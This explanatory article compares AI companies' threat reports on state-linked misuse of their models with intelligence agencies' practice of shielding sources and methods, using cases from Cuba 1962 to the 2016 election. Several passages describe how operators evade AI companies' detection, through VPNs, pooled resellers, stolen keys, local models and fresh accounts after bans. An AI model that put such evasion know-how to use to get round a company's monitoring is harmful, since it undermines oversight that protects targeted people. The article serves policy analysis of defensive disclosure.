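# How AI companies report state-linked misuse without exposing how they detected it

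## What is the sources-and-methods problem, and why do AI companies have it?

Intelligence agencies use the phrase "sources and methods" for the people, access and techniques through which they learn things. The sources-and-methods problem is that the evidence an agency could publish to persuade outsiders often also shows the target how the agency got it, and the target can then shut off the source. If the agency withholds the evidence, it keeps the source but has to ask everyone to take its word. Since 2024, companies that run large AI models have faced a version of this choice. When they find state-linked users misusing their models and publish accounts of the activity, called threat reports, they have to decide how much to say about how they found it.

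For example, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an influence operation, an effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic linked the operation "with high confidence" to government officials of the United Arab Emirates. A single user built a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, set up a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one, ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. The main target was the Muslim Brotherhood, a transnational Islamist movement.

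Anthropic supplied some of the evidence a reader would need to believe this. The user had given Claude a standing instruction file that listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The user also paid for the social media network. But a file like that could come from a government office, a contractor, or a consultant hoping to become a contractor. To tell which, an outsider would want the whole file, the account's registration and payment records, its connection logs, and whatever else gave the investigators "high confidence". Anthropic quoted a few phrases from the operation's documents but left out the records. Its only explanation of how it found the account was that the activity came up in "internal investigations".

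Most of the details in these records that would persuade a sceptic would also help the operator avoid detection. They would show whether the investigators had started from the payment, the connection, the wording of the file or the fake accounts outside the company's service. The operator would then use a different card and a different route to the internet for the next account, and would not list any officials in its instruction file.

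### The terms

Attribution is the judgement that a particular person, group or state is behind an operation. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin points out that "who did it?" can mean which machine, which human at the keyboard, or which party bears ultimate responsibility. In Lin's invented example, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco using a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen. George has hijacked her machine from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose boss is a close friend of a senior operative in Russia's security service. The operative recently complained to the boss about activity at the San Francisco facility. An IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) can lead an investigator to Karen's machine. Identifying George takes more evidence, and whether Russia is responsible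 is partly a legal and political question that technical logs can't settle.

An AI company starts from an account instead of a machine, but it also has to establish a link to a government. "State-linked" can mean that a government runs an operation, that the operator works for a government, or only that the operator is aligned with one, and evidence for one of these may not support another.

Companies therefore often attach a confidence level (low, moderate or high) to individual judgements within a case, to show how well supported each one is. When Anthropic described a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, it had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tends to describe its doubts in words instead of grading them.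 It found, for example, that an account from one China-linked operation had posted images previously shared by accounts from another, but called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

A detection signal is any observable feature that lets an AI company find or link accounts that are misusing its model. Attribution evidence consists of facts that support naming an actor. In May 2026 an automated filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and that block was the detection signal. The application also indicated that the work would take place at a military research institute, which bears on who was behind it. An email address can also be attribution evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups security firms already tracked.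 Someone had registered at least one of the accounts with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

The distinction matters because a company can sometimes publish facts that help identify an operator while withholding those that help detect one. This is harder when the same fact serves both purposes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who posed as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is typical of the mainland, and worked mostly during mainland business hours. Habits like these help show where an operator is based, and could also help find the operator's next account.

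In computer security, an indicator of compromise is a concrete trace that defenders can search for, such as a domain, an IP address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Tactics, techniques and procedures are an actor's habitual ways of working. Anthropic reported on a Russian-speaking espionage operator who broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that delivered malware. The addresses of those pages are indicators. Redirecting guests through hotel Wi-Fi is a technique, which defenders can still watch for after the addresses change. Techniques can also support a cautious attribution. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company could not determine the location or nationality of a set of fraudulent job applicants, but judged their behaviour consistent with publicly known North Korean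 schemes to place IT workers in foreign firms.

### What a company sees when it hosts the model

Claude and ChatGPT run on computers that their makers own or rent, so users' requests and the models' answers pass through those computers. Each company can run automated filters over this traffic, store it for a time, and have investigators read what the filters flag. It also holds account details, typically an email address, a means of payment and the IP addresses the user connected from.

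The maker of a downloadable model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy on their own hardware. The requests stay on that hardware, so the maker can't inspect them and has no account to ban.

In a case from February 2026, according to OpenAI, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, as part of a much larger effort that used locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. If the user had edited the reports with a local model instead, OpenAI would have known little beyond the refused request. Local models also limited what Anthropic could do in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to engineer a phone-surveillance platform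 for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant stopped the engineering work but not the platform.

Even a company that hosts the model sees only part of an operation. Operators hide their location behind virtual private networks (VPNs), buy access from resellers who pool many customers behind one account, or use stolen access keys so their traffic looks like the rightful owner's. Some reach the model through services that keep no record of the content. Others split their work across several AI companies. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

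The problem is older than any of these products. Lin notes that in April 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for technology that would let the government expose individual hackers "without damaging sources and methods". But an AI company has less to keep secret than an intelligence agency does. An agency that taps a phone usually depends on the target not knowing about the tap. A ChatGPT user can easily find out that OpenAI is able to inspect requests, but not which features of the requests or the account set off an investigation.

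### Reporting since 2024

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* traces the company's series of reports back to a February 2024 post on state-affiliated users. In May 2024 OpenAI announced its first removal of influence operations, which Michigan Public covered in *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). By 2025 reporting was routine, with OpenAI publishing in February, June and October, and Anthropic in March, August and November. OpenAI then added shorter reports on single topics, including *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June 2026. The Anthropic report with the UAE case, published on September 10, 2026, runs to more than 140 pages and covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to biological misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on the misuse of Gemini and other tools, followed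 in November.

### Banning, announcing and explaining

A company that catches a state-linked user can do three things, and each gives away something different.

A company can ban the account, which tells the user that it noticed something, though not necessarily what. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, so a user there who loses an account may have broken only the location rule. In May 2026 Anthropic banned two researchers who were working on toxins, both for breaking its regional rules. Neither could tell from the ban alone whether anyone had looked at the toxin work. A ban also delays a user for only a limited time. The operator of the platform behind the virus application was back within days, and within weeks was working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Still, a ban discloses something, and an intelligence agency can often avoid that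 disclosure by continuing to listen. A company that finds someone using its product to track dissidents can hardly leave the account open to gather intelligence.

If the company announces the ban, other people also learn of the operation, including some who may have been part of it without knowing. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that a Russian operation had recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute, and that OpenAI believed these recruits had no idea who they were working for. An announcement also tells the operator slightly more than the ban did, because it shows how much of the operation's activity the company linked together. For example, Anthropic wrote that one producer of fake news in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The producer knows how many accounts it really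 used, so it can work out how many, if any, Anthropic missed.

If a company explains how it found an account, the operator learns what to change. How much this weakens future detection depends on where the clue came from. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that a group of ChatGPT users in Russia had been promoting. One piece of evidence was an article on the institute's website about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, and a machine translator had evidently left the word untranslated. The operators can now use a better translator, but the article was public, so citing it revealed nothing about OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed much less about the accounts themselves, reporting only that the users prompted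 in Russian, connected through VPNs and "very likely originated in Russia". Anthropic credited its discovery of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic to a tip from outside investigators. Disclosing that source revealed nothing about Anthropic's filters.

### Who reads a threat report

OpenAI and Anthropic write their misuse reports for readers who want different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) names the industry and "wider society" as its intended readers, while Anthropic lists other developers, governments and civil society.

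The public and journalists want to know whether the accusation is true and whether it matters. They need attribution evidence, preferably evidence that someone outside the company can check. In the Burke Institute case, such evidence came from the institute's roster, which listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, none of them had ever heard of the institute.

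Defenders, the people who protect networks and moderate platforms, want indicators and techniques, which they can usually use without knowing which government is responsible. Governments want to know who is responsible, with enough evidence to justify a warning, a sanction or a prosecution. Other AI companies want information that would help them find the same actor among their own users. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots posts after a tip from OpenAI. But AI companies also compete with each other. Several of the Chinese AI developers that Anthropic accused in September of covertly copying Claude's abilities sell competing models, so the accusation needs more support than Anthropic's word.

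The accused also read the report, and they want to know what the company saw, what it missed and how it was looking. They may also want to deny everything, which is easy when the report gives little detail. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) includes a response to the accusation about Japan's prime minister, in which the speaker said only that they were not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis" for it.

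A public report reaches all of these readers at once, so companies often divide the material, which is known as tiered release. For a network of about 70 fake news sites, Anthropic published a sample of the domains and made the full list available separately. When it exposed a group of fraudulent dating apps, it sent the details of how they had got past app-store review directly to Apple and Google. Companies also omit details for reasons other than protecting a detection signal. In its biological cases, Anthropic withheld the institutions and countries because the users were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm, and exposure might endanger them.

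## How do intelligence agencies decide what to reveal?

A US official who wants to publish secret evidence against a foreign state has to decide whether the law allows it, whether publishing would do more good than harm, who must approve it, and how much they can reveal without exposing the source.

### The legal duty and its exception

The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, must protect "intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure" under section 3024 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. This duty covers only unauthorized disclosure, so officials can still approve a release. The same subsection requires the Director to "maximize the dissemination of intelligence", partly by having agencies write reports without source information so that people with lower security clearances, or none, can read them.

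President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), sets the rules for classifying individual facts. An official may classify a fact only if it falls into one of eight categories, one of which includes intelligence sources and methods. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that an unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause. The fact is Confidential if the expected damage is less than serious, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". Officials may not classify something to hide a violation of the law or to avoid embarrassment.

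Officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. This is relevant to attribution because ten details about a hacking operation, each harmless alone, can together show which of the hackers' machines the agency was watching.

The order gives human sources the longest protection. Historically valuable records normally become public after 25 years, but an agency head can exempt those whose release would identify a human source or make a still-usable method less effective. The exemption for methods normally ends after 50 years, but the one for human sources continues.

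The order also has a public-interest exception. Officials must presume that properly classified information needs protection, but "in some exceptional cases" the public interest in disclosure may outweigh that need, and then they should declassify it. The decision is at the discretion of the agency's head or its senior official for classification, and the exception gives nobody a right to challenge it in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) points out that the order never defines "public interest". Officials therefore have almost no guidance on how to weigh it against the need for protection.

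### Weighing gain against loss

Officials decide what to reveal by making a gain/loss assessment, in which they compare what a disclosure would achieve with the future intelligence they would lose. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) sets out a framework for doing this when a government is deciding whether to name a hacker.

Intelligence agencies start with what they want a disclosure to achieve. A government might want to establish that a kind of attack is unacceptable, deter or stop the attacker, make the attacker waste time rebuilding its tools, help defenders, build ties with allies, or raise the standing of its own agencies. These goals call for different disclosures because defenders and allied governments need different evidence.

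Egloff and Smeets describe four sets of factors that make attribution easier or harder: intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation, and what the government can do afterwards. The intelligence factors include how certain the government is and what it would lose by making the accusation. If the accused hackers change their methods, go quiet or abandon the operation, an allied agency that was watching them may lose track of them too.

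Disclosure can also produce intelligence. Hackers who learn they have been caught have to clean up and work out how it happened, and an agency that still has access can watch them. Egloff and Smeets suggest that an agency could publish the techniques it sees least well, to push hackers towards ones it sees better. They call this advanced tradecraft, and it requires the agency to know its own blind spots.

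Secrecy may also be worth less than it appears, because others may be following the same hackers. Canada's signals intelligence agency and Kaspersky, a Russian security company, were both tracking the same French espionage operation. A government protects little by staying silent if a company is about to publish anyway.

Egloff and Smeets apply their framework to a Russian attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. On April 13, 2018, after a tip from British intelligence, Dutch officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a car full of hacking equipment near the organisation's headquarters. In October the Dutch government held a press conference and showed the men's passports, photographs of their equipment, and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. Egloff and Smeets judge that the Dutch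 and British services lost little or no intelligence by revealing this evidence, because it came from catching the men in the act. If the Dutch had learned the same facts by breaking into GRU computers, they could hardly have made them public. The story also stayed secret for almost six months, which gave the Dutch time to coordinate with allies.

Egloff and Smeets's framework lists considerations without weighting them, and they do not offer it as a formula, so two officials could apply it to the same case and disagree. The losses and gains from disclosure are also hard to compare. An agency can often name the intercept or informant it stands to lose, but nobody can say beforehand how many foreign governments a press conference will persuade. This difference probably favours secrecy when the agency that owns the source decides alone.

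### Who approves the release

An intelligence agency often doesn't decide alone what to reveal. The official who classified a document can declassify it, and so can that official's successor or supervisor. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify it, and must first consult the head of the agency that produced the information but doesn't need the agency's consent.

The President can declassify documents from any part of the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Intelligence Committee can also vote to publish classified information. The President then has five days to object in writing, and if he does, the full Senate considers the question in closed session.

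For a serious cyber incident, US officials also have to agree on a political response. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) describes how the Cyber Response Group, chaired by a White House representative, brings together the main departments, the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency to consider what the government should say publicly. The group can refer the decision to more senior committees of the National Security Council.

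Germany spreads the power to decide more widely. Any of the ministries involved can start the process after a suspected foreign attack on German networks. The intelligence services and the national cybersecurity agency gather technical information, while the Foreign Office consults allies and then recommends whether to respond and whether to do so publicly. The Foreign Office, the interior and defence ministries and the Chancellery must all agree on the decision. The interior ministry, which oversees the domestic intelligence service, can therefore hold up an accusation that would expose one of that service's sources. In the United States an agency can object, but the President can overrule it.

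The US rules hardly changed in 2025 and 2026. A law of December 18, 2025 moved the duty to protect sources and methods from subsection (i) to subsection (h), according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, but did not change its wording. However, a release in July 2025 showed that consultation can give an agency little protection. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard published a House committee's report on Russia and the 2016 election with few redactions. The Washington Post reported that, with President Trump's support, she had overridden objections from the CIA and other agencies, which wanted to keep more of the report secret to protect sources and methods.

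### Releasing the conclusion without the source

Officials who decide to release intelligence can limit what it gives away in several ways. The most common is sanitising, which means rewriting the intelligence to keep its conclusion but prevent readers from inferring the source. Agencies often do this in advance with a tear line, a passage that gives the substance of a classified report without the sensitive details. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires agencies to write tear lines "for the broadest possible readership" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

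Suppose a classified report reads, "In a phone call on March 3, the deputy minister told the head of the cyber unit to attack the port." The tear line might read, "The ministry ordered the attack on the port in early March." A police force or an ally could act on the second version without learning about the phone tap. But if only two people knew of the order, the ministry could work out that one of them had talked or been overheard. To be safe, the agency might have to drop the date and the ministry, but then the sentence would persuade hardly anyone.

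In the 1980s the Reagan administration published aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America but did not say where or how it had obtained them. Democrats accused the administration of choosing the pictures for political reasons. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe the case in an essay on Good Authority.

A second way is to find a public source for the same fact. In March 2023, German and South Korean authorities issued a warning about a hacking group called Kimsuky. They didn't accuse North Korea themselves but, as Rupp and Paulus note, reported in a footnote that security experts regularly link the group to North Korean intelligence. Citing a company's report in this way reduces the pressure to publish secret evidence and may spare officials the gain/loss argument altogether, but the accusation is then only as reliable as the company's evidence.

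Officials can also delay disclosure. Egloff and Smeets advise a government to go public only after it has learned as much as it can from watching the adversary. But if the hackers are still inside a hospital's network, they can keep harming the hospital while the government waits.

### What a confidence level tells an outsider

If the evidence has to stay secret, an agency can at least report how good it thinks the evidence is. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, requires analysts to explain both how likely they think an event or development is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. An analyst could think an attack is very likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one untested informant. Under the directive, confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding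 of the topic.

The directive did not define the levels, and a paper from the National Intelligence University reports that agencies have used them inconsistently as a result. In 2018, ODNI defined them for cyber attribution (quoted in Rupp and Paulus). High confidence means "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps.

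These definitions help, but an outsider who reads "high confidence" still learns only how the agency rates its own evidence. The outsider can't tell from the label whether the judgement rests on one source or ten, or whether another agency saw the same evidence and disagreed. The outsider also can't check how often the agency's earlier high-confidence judgements turned out to be right.

Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must describe their sources well enough for readers inside the government to judge the quality of the evidence. A confidence level was meant to accompany that description, but the public usually gets the level without the description.

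### What governments publish in practice

Rupp and Paulus examined 164 official attributions of cyber operations to foreign states from May 2014 to May 2023. The United States made 109 of them, Germany 32 (including some by the European Union on behalf of its members), Australia 17 and Japan 6.

| How often | What the attributions contained |
|---|---|
| Always | Some description of the operation, and some identification of the actor |
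| Often | The targets or victims, the timing, and reasons for making the accusation |
| Sometimes | The damage, a message to the accused state, or a reference to evidence |
| Rarely | A level of confidence or likelihood |

Governments often said little about their evidence in attribution statements. Germany once cited only "reliable findings", and a third of Australia's statements mentioned advice from its intelligence agencies. Governments gave more detail in technical advisories, which included indicators of compromise and descriptions of the hackers' techniques. Since 2020 the United States has sometimes issued such an advisory alongside a political accusation or an indictment.

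But as Rupp and Paulus stress, this technical evidence can link an attack only to a particular group of hackers, not to a government. So a government can publish pages of file hashes and still be asking readers to trust its claim about who ordered the attack.

The study is a limited guide to how governments decide, because it covers only what four Western-aligned states chose to publish, and two thirds of the cases are American. It can't show how often governments identified an attacker and kept quiet, or whether they left out evidence to protect a source. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance*, a later essay by one of the study's authors, suggests that a state may also be vague to avoid revealing how serious an attack has to be before it responds, since an attacker who knew that could stay just below that level.

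The United States told the UN in 2021 that international law doesn't oblige a state to reveal the evidence behind an attribution. It added that public attributions should, "wherever feasible", include enough evidence for others to check them.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 President Kennedy authorised his ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, to confront the Soviet Union with U-2 spy plane photographs of its missile sites in Cuba. The public did not learn until later that the United States and Britain were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. The photographs alone could support the accusation, so Kennedy could leave Penkovsky out. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, suggests that the decision to show the photographs was easier because the Soviets already knew about the U-2 and what it could do.

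Despite the secrecy, Soviet authorities arrested Penkovsky on October 22 and later executed him. The arrest came three days before Stevenson showed the photographs at the UN, so his presentation can't have caused it.

Carnegie and Carson write that, according to memos since declassified, publishing the photographs did "considerable damage" to sources and methods. This can be true even if Harrington is right about the aircraft, because knowing that a plane flies overhead doesn't reveal how much detail its camera records. President Eisenhower had made the opposite choice before the 1960 election. U-2 photographs could have shown that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles, but he kept them secret and let the public go on worrying about a "missile gap".

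### Libya, 1986

On April 5, 1986, a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers killed three people. Nine days later President Reagan announced air strikes on Libya on television and described the evidence. He said that on March 25 the Libyan government had sent orders for an attack from Tripoli to its mission in East Berlin, that the mission had replied on April 4 that the attack would take place the next morning, and that it had then reported its success. Reagan published no transcripts, but the dates and route of the messages were enough for Libya to work out that the United States was reading its diplomatic traffic.

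Writers on intelligence have often said that Libya then changed its codes, but a reaction in Iran is better documented. In 2020 The Washington Post published an investigation of Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned. It reported that Iran knew Libya used the company's machines and, after Reagan's speech, grew more worried about its own. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen. A gain/loss assessment that counted only the Libyan intercepts would have missed the risk of losing intercepts from other countries where the same method worked.

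### Ukraine, 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Biden administration published intelligence about Russia's plans, hoping to discredit Russia's pretexts before it could use them. The troop build-up was already public, since commercial satellites had photographed it and people along the route had filmed equipment moving west. Russia's intentions were much harder to see, and in November 2021 an unnamed European diplomat still saw no sign that President Putin meant to invade. Harrington explains that the American releases filled this gap. They were also harder to check than a photograph, because evidence of a leader's intentions often comes from a person close to the leader or from an intercepted conversation.

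In one release, the US government alleged that Russia was planning a fake video of an attack to justify an invasion. At a State Department briefing on February 3, 2022, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the spokesman, Ned Price, for the evidence. Price replied that the government had declassified the information and that he had just presented it. Lee objected that a statement from Price was not evidence. Both had a point, because the government had declassified its conclusion, as sanitising is meant to allow, but had given Lee nothing he could check.

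Harrington, writing in the first week of the war, also pointed out that if the video never appeared, it could be because the intelligence was wrong or because the publicity had led Russia to drop the plan.

Russia's invasion on February 24 confirmed the administration's warning of an attack, which many people had doubted. This made the administration's other warnings more credible, including those it had never supported with evidence, but it did not prove them. For example, the invasion could not show whether anyone had planned the video. Accusations about hackers or fake accounts rarely get even this much confirmation, because later public events seldom reveal who was behind them.

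## What does a vague accusation cost?

In December 2014 the US government accused North Korea of hacking Sony Pictures Entertainment and kept part of its evidence secret. Many security researchers didn't believe the accusation. In January officials released a little more evidence, which the researchers also criticized. Later that month the press reported the probable source of the secret evidence.

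### Sony Pictures, 2014

On November 24, 2014, malware wiped computers across Sony's network. Attackers who called themselves the Guardians of Peace then published films, internal documents and executives' emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The attackers did not tie their demands to the film until December 8, after the press had begun to speculate about North Korea's involvement. On December 16 they threatened cinemas, and the next day Sony cancelled the release.

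On December 19, the FBI accused the North Korean government of the attack on Sony. Its *Update in Sony Investigation* said that "the need to protect sensitive sources and methods" prevented the bureau from sharing everything, and gave three grounds for the conclusion. The malware resembled malware that North Korean actors had written before. IP addresses associated with North Korean infrastructure had communicated with addresses written into the Sony malware. The tools resembled those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters, which the FBI attributed to North Korea.

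Marc Rogers, who ran security for the DEF CON hacker conference, replied two days later in *Why I still dont think it’s likely that North Korea hacked Sony* (Rogers, 2014). He objected that hackers sell, leak and reuse code, so two similar pieces of malware can have different authors. It was also unsettled who had carried out the South Korean attacks, which the security company Symantec had blamed on a gang that might or might not have worked for North Korea. Rogers also thought that the FBI had counted the same evidence twice, once as malware and once as tools.

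Rogers then looked at seven addresses from the malware, which were in Thailand, Poland, Italy, Bolivia, Singapore, Cyprus and the United States. All but the American one appeared to be public proxies, machines that anyone can route traffic through to hide their location, and ordinary criminals had used them too. This doesn't quite answer the FBI, which had alleged that other machines, associated with North Korea, had contacted these addresses. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know which machines contacted the proxies, when, and who else was using them. The FBI published none of this, so Rogers checked the evidence that was available.

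In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2014) noted that the FBI had based its conclusion only "in part" on the published clues. He thought the National Security Agency (NSA) might have much better evidence, such as phone calls about the plan. But he added that he could have written the same about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and the government was wrong about those. His other possible culprits included North Koreans acting on their own, pranksters who got the idea of the film from the news, and hackers whose work North Korea had later taken over.

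Other experts accepted the accusation. Krebs (2014), an independent journalist, set out evidence from earlier attacks that pointed to North Korea, but acknowledged that many readers remained unconvinced. CrowdStrike, a security company that had tracked the same hackers for years, agreed with the FBI.

On January 7, 2015, days after President Obama imposed new sanctions on North Korea, FBI Director James Comey tried to answer the doubters in a speech at Fordham University. Hackett (2015), in *FBI director*, printed the remarks in full. Comey said he wanted to show the public as much as he could about the "why" and "the bad guys as little as possible about the how". He then disclosed a newly declassified detail. The hackers had nearly always used proxies when they emailed threats to Sony's staff or posted statements online, but several times they "got sloppy" and connected directly, from addresses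 "exclusively used by the North Koreans".

Comey added that a red team, a group assigned to look for other explanations, had reached the same conclusion. At the same conference, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said the North Korean military's Reconnaissance General Bureau had overseen the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack*.

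Until Comey's disclosure, the public case against North Korea had rested mostly on resemblances to earlier attacks. His claim that the people threatening Sony had connected from North Korea was more direct evidence, but he gave no addresses, dates or messages, so nobody outside the government could check it.

The sceptics replied that IP addresses prove little. In The Christian Science Monitor's *After Comey's speech, critics still unconvinced by the FBI's Sony hack theories*, the security specialist Brian Honan said that hackers can fake an address or take over the computer behind it. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure asked how the FBI could tell that the emails came from the hackers. Rogers (2015), in *Response to the latest Sony comments by FBI Director Comey*, raised the same doubt and said that direct connections that had controlled Sony's machines or carried the stolen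 data out would have been more persuasive. Christopher Budd, a communications manager at the security company Trend Micro, asked whether the slip was intentional. The next month, Chatham House's *Expert view* (2015) added that malware had infected many North Korean computers, which could have let any hacker route an attack through them.

Each of these replies describes how the addresses could mislead, but none is evidence that they did. To frame North Korea this way, someone would have needed to control a North Korean connection, use it only a few times, and break off as if by accident. That is possible, but a careless hacker is a simpler explanation.

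The sceptics had a stronger case when they asked for the addresses themselves. The blogger Scot Terban wanted the FBI to publish its logs because "It's not like North Korea doesn't know." The North Koreans knew which addresses they had used, and Comey had just told them that the United States had seen the slips. Keeping the addresses secret therefore protected little else, unless the exact times would have shown where the Americans were watching from. Publishing the addresses would have let researchers check who owned them and let network administrators block them. Critics of Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report also complained that it lacked indicators.

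In an SC Magazine reader poll that week, about 36 percent of respondents believed that North Korea was responsible. Respondents were self-selected and there was no earlier poll for comparison, so the figure can't show whether Comey had changed any minds. Egloff (2019), in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, argues that the declassified evidence weakened the government's claim because it gave commentators specific data to explain in other ways. This describes the published reaction well, but Egloff didn't measure what people believed before and after the speech.

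Less than two weeks after the speech, The New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korea's networks since 2010. According to CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea for Sony* (2015), the NSA broke into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the internet and planted malware in networks that North Korean hackers used. CIO's *Inside North Korea's network, NSA saw signs of Sony attack* adds that the Times drew on former officials and an NSA document that the German magazine Der Spiegel had published.

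The report explained why officials had been so sure so quickly. It also explained why they hadn't warned Sony, since the NSA had understood the signs of the attack only afterward. But knowing that the NSA had access to a network doesn't show what it saw there. Researchers still had no logs, because Comey had withheld evidence to protect the method, even though the North Koreans could now read about that method in a newspaper.

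In 2018 US prosecutors published a long criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. It relied heavily on email and social media records that the FBI had obtained with search warrants, so prosecutors could make a detailed case without describing the NSA's access. Egloff notes that Seth Rogen, the director of *The Interview*, still said that year that he did not believe North Korea was behind the hack.

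### The 2016 election

Private companies published evidence about the Russian hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the Democratic Party, months before the US government did. On June 14, 2016, the DNC and CrowdStrike announced that two Russian espionage groups had been in its network. Four other security companies, Fidelis, ThreatConnect, SecureWorks and Mandiant, supported the finding. The Obama administration waited until October, largely because it feared appearing to interfere in the election. FBI Director James Comey drafted an article blaming Russia in August, but it was never published.

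| Date | Official document | Who was accused | Evidence for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2016 | Joint statement by the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence | The Russian government | The leaks fitted Russian methods and motives |
| December 29, 2016 | Technical report by Homeland Security and the FBI | Russian civilian and military intelligence | Indicators and techniques, with little to tie them to Russia |
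| January 6, 2017 | Declassified intelligence assessment | President Putin, and the GRU for hacking and leaking | Conclusions and confidence levels, without the full supporting intelligence |
| July 13, 2018 | Criminal indictment | Twelve named GRU officers | Dated actions, accounts, servers, searches and payments |

Security experts doubted this accusation less than the one about Sony. Nextgov's *You Don’t Need to Catch Hackers in the Act, but Cyber Attribution* (2016) described the consultant Jeffrey Carr, who had also disputed the Sony attribution, as one of the few analysts who remained wholly unconvinced. The government's evidence was hardly better than in 2014, so the companies that had examined the hack independently probably made the difference.

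The thin official case left more room for doubt outside the profession. On December 11, 2016, President-elect Trump said that the intelligence agencies had "no idea if it's Russia, or China, or somebody". In 2017, The Nation magazine questioned the January assessment and published a theory that an insider had leaked the DNC's emails. In its editor's note to *A Leak or a Hack?* (2017), the magazine complained that the assessment had received little serious public scrutiny.

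The indictment gave the sceptics far more to examine. Prosecutors attributed particular acts to particular officers in two GRU units, including sending the email that tricked the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign into giving up his password. They also traced payments from the same pool of bitcoin for a server that hosted the DCLeaks website, which published stolen emails, and for a VPN account that someone later used to log in to the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0".

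Guccifer 2.0 appeared on June 15, 2016, the day after CrowdStrike's announcement, and claimed to be a lone hacker with no link to Russia. The January assessment had already connected this persona to the GRU without showing how. According to the indictment, someone logged in to a Moscow server run by a GRU unit on the afternoon of June 15 and searched for English phrases such as "some hundred sheets" and "worldwide known". About two hours later, Guccifer 2.0 published a first blog post containing the same phrases.

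Anyone could compare those phrases with the post, but only the investigators could see the record of the searches. An indictment is also an accusation. A US grand jury needs only probable cause to issue one, and the officers were in Russia, where no American court could try them. Even so, anyone who still thought Guccifer 2.0 was an independent hacker now had to explain the searches, the bitcoin and the shared VPN account.

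This detail probably did the United States some harm, because GRU officers could learn from it that investigators had a record of what someone had typed on their server on a particular afternoon. The indictment doesn't include how investigators got that record, and the searches were two years old when it was published, so the GRU had had plenty of time to replace the server anyway.

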